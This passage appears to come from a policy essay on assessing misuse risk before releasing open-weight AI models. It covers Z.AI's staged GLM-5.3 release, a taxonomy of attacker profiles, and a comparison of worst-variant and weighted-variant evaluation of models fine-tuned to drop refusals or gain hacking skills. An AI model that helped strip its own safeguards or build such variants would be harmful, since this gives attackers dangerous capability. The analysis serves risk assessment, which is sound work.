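Z.AI releases open-weight models, and three of the framework's eight named contributors come from the company. The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, a model with about 750 billion weights that the company announced on 14 August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI's vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access, including through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

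Z.AI's statements at the time support the central claim that it delayed the weights for safety reasons. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Z.AI's Li Zixuan as saying the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

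The order of the earlier stages is less clear. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that customers could use the model through Z.AI's coding products and API from the day of the announcement. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai initially limited only the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users. On these accounts, broader access began before the two weeks of evaluation ended.

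The partners may have done their work before 14 August, which would make the framework's order correct. My Big Plunge mentions earlier tests with Chinese security teams, which found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. But those tests measured how well Z.AI's systems find flaws in other people's software. They don't show whether the model's safeguards hold or what an attacker could turn the model into.

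It is also unclear what the two weeks of evaluation found. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on 16 tests of ability, three of them in cybersecurity. It gives no results for safeguards or for variants fine-tuned for misuse, although worst-case testing of such variants is a necessary step under the framework. Z.AI may have done this testing and kept the results private, perhaps because they contained dangerous details. But completing the evaluation doesn't mean the model passed it, and outsiders can't tell why the model needed restrictions on 14 August but not on 28 August.

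The restrictions on sensitive functions can't have lasted beyond that date for anyone able to run the model. According to Axios, Z.AI acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register to use their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.AI's licence allows fine-tuning. IT之家 reports that it requires a security review only of organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, so the requirement will apply to very few attackers.

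A delay can still reduce risk if defenders use it to fix flaws. Of the 2,436 flaws, 53 were public when Z.AI announced the model, and the company was still notifying the affected projects about many of the rest. If many remained unfixed two weeks later, anyone with the computing power to run GLM-5.3 could start looking for them. The right length for a delay depends on how quickly maintainers can work, and two weeks seems short for more than 2,000 repairs.

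GLM-5.3 also shows how much ability further training can add. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, its predecessor in Z.AI's open-weight line, and the company attributes every improvement to later training. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks on real software flaws, was 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse a year earlier, the model's cybersecurity ability barely improved. Anyone who had relied on that result to assess GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated what a well-resourced actor could do with the same base model.

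Even Z.AI writes that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. Press accounts differ on whether Z.AI was trying to develop it. Axios reports that Z.AI had the model practise cybersecurity tasks, while KrASIA says the ability appeared as the company trained the model on longer and more varied software work. If KrASIA is right, an honest company could unintentionally make a model better at hacking by fine-tuning it for ordinary programming.

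### Describing an attacker by six attributes

Four classes of actor are too few for designing a test. A "professional team" could be three contractors with $20,000 or 50 engineers with $5 million, and they wouldn't make the same variants. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Q. Zhang at Tsinghua University, describes attackers in more detail. It rates them on six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

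| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Uses a model through an existing interface | Does things that experts thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has mastered the field and can innovate in it |
| Organizational capacity | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities in sustained use |
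| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | Six months or more |

Zhang took the attributes from earlier work on theft of model weights, biological weapons, the deterrence of weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks. The tiers come partly from theories of how people acquire skills and how terrorist groups organize themselves, and partly from data. The financial tiers, for instance, draw on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. By contrast, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

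The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. One source records how long terrorists planned their attacks, and the other records how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed them. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation and treats both only as rough guides.

A full profile is a much more precise version of B, the user's resources. Developers often leave B vague. Zhang looked at the safety policies of 12 developers and found that some described an attacker's education, budget and schedule, while others wrote only "well-resourced" or "low-skilled". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe attackers at all in the fields he examined. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published nothing of the kind, though they have the least control over their models after release.

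Two of Zhang's invented attackers show why the detail matters. One is a radicalized microbiology graduate student who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with little money but several months to spend. The other is a group of five criminals who have more money and better technical skills, but know little about their target and want to be paid within a week. Both are "moderately capable", but the student already knows the science and would mainly want help with planning, so a test of long-term planning would be a better measure of the danger the student poses. A test of factual recall would be more useful for assessing the danger from the criminals, who need the model to supply knowledge.

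On Zhang's scale, only people in the top two tiers of technical sophistication can change a model's weights, so the student can't make a variant but may be able to download one. The taxonomy leaves out this possibility, but a profile of a single attacker has to include what other people have already published. The four classes in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework are more useful here because the framework also describes how the classes depend on each other.

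The taxonomy doesn't estimate how common any profile is, and Zhang leaves the question of acceptable risk to later work. The taxonomy's tiers allow 12,500 profiles, and a developer can test only a few of them. Assigning someone to a tier also requires judgment. Zhang writes that the student has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer products, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication. But Zhang puts the student in the next tier up, which is for people who run their own models.

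### Three models under both approaches

The two approaches can be compared on three invented models, again with a threshold of 60. The weak model has Model Y's scores from earlier, and both strong models have Model X's, so the strong models differ only in how people access them. The skills column assumes a team with $5 million.

| Model | As released | Refusals removed | Dangerous skills trained in | Worst-variant standard | Weighing several variants |
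|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, open weights | 25 | 35 | 40 | Pass | Publish the weights |
| Strong, hosted with fine-tuning | 5 | 70 | 73 | Fail | Offer fine-tuning only if the controls pass a realistic test |
| Strong, open weights | 5 | 70 | 73 | Fail | Keep the weights private |

The weak model passes under both approaches because none of its variants reaches 60. The assessor's choice of weights doesn't change this result, so an assessor needn't spend much time guessing who the model's attackers are.

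For the strong open-weight model, the assessor might at first give the stripped variant a small weight, since few people know how to make it. But once somebody uploads it, everyone who wants to misuse the model and has the hardware can use this copy, which scores 70. That score is already over the threshold, so the assessor rejects the release under both approaches, even if the version with added skills stays private.

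Assessing several variants changes the verdict only for the hosted model. Suppose 100 people want to misuse it. Screening, bans and lack of skill limit 95 of them to the released version, while five obtain a variant stripped of its safeguards and keep it long enough to be useful. Those five can't give copies to the others, though they could share its answers. Under the worst-variant standard, the model still scores 70, the same as if all 100 had the variant.

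The assessor should report how many attackers get a variant over the threshold and how much harm each could do, rather than average the scores. The average for the hosted model is (95 × 5 + 5 × 70) / 100, or about 8, which is far below 60 and makes the model look harmless even though five people have a variant over the threshold. As with Birch's customers, five may be tolerable for scam emails but not for biological weapons, where the verdict should be the same as under the worst-variant standard.

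### Guesses and convenient choices

The obvious objection is that the variants' weights are guesses. Nobody knows whether two, five or 20 people in 100 would get a harmful variant past a provider's controls. Z.AI's surprise at GLM-5.3 suggests that even D(v) is hard to predict when someone trains new skills into a model.

The worst-variant standard also relies on guesses, though fewer. An assessor who assumes an attacker with $5 million in effect gives zero weight to anyone with $50 million. Assessing several variants makes such choices explicit, but each added weight could be wrong. An assessor can limit the effect of these errors by repeating the assessment with a high and a low estimate. If the hosted model is acceptable whether two attackers get through or 20, the exact number doesn't matter. If the verdict changes, the assessor should say so and probably use the higher figure for severe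 harms.

Developers may also choose weights that favor their own models. A company that wants to publish a model can describe its likely attackers as lone novices, give every dangerous variant a weight near zero and put the model in the green zone. The framework makes this fairly easy, because an overall judgment along four dimensions gives outsiders little to check. An assessment based on the worst variant is harder to manipulate, because one dangerous variant is enough to raise the model's risk rating.

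Zhang proposes that developers specify their attackers before running any tests, as medical researchers register a trial before they know its outcome. An independent body would then check whether the tests matched the description, and keep a public register. This would stop a developer from inventing a weaker attacker after a bad result. Because the developer could still choose a weak one at the start, a regulator or industry body would also have to set some minimum attacker profiles that everyone must test.

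Another objection is that assessing several variants achieves nothing for open-weight models, because it reduces to judging them by their worst variant. This is right for the strong open-weight model. Both approaches give the same answer for any open-weight model that is dangerous without its refusals, so the assessor does not need to estimate how much weight to give each variant.

The approaches can still disagree about an open-weight model that becomes dangerous only after expensive training. Suppose the weak model's scores were 25 as released, 35 without refusals and 65 after a $5 million effort to add dangerous skills. It would fail the worst-variant standard for an attacker with that budget. An assessor who weighs the variants would also ask who would spend the money and whether they would share the result. A government might keep the variant to itself, and might have been able to build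 something similar anyway. An honest biotechnology company, like the one METR worried about in its review of gpt-oss, might publish its retrained model without realizing what else the model could do.

Some evidence suggests that few people retrain the largest models. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* showed about 410,000 downloads in a month but listed only three fine-tuned variants, along with 37 compressed copies. The page doesn't include private variants, though, and if even one of the three public ones were harmful, anyone could download it. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, the developer should base its assessment on who could make the variant at any time while the model is still in use.
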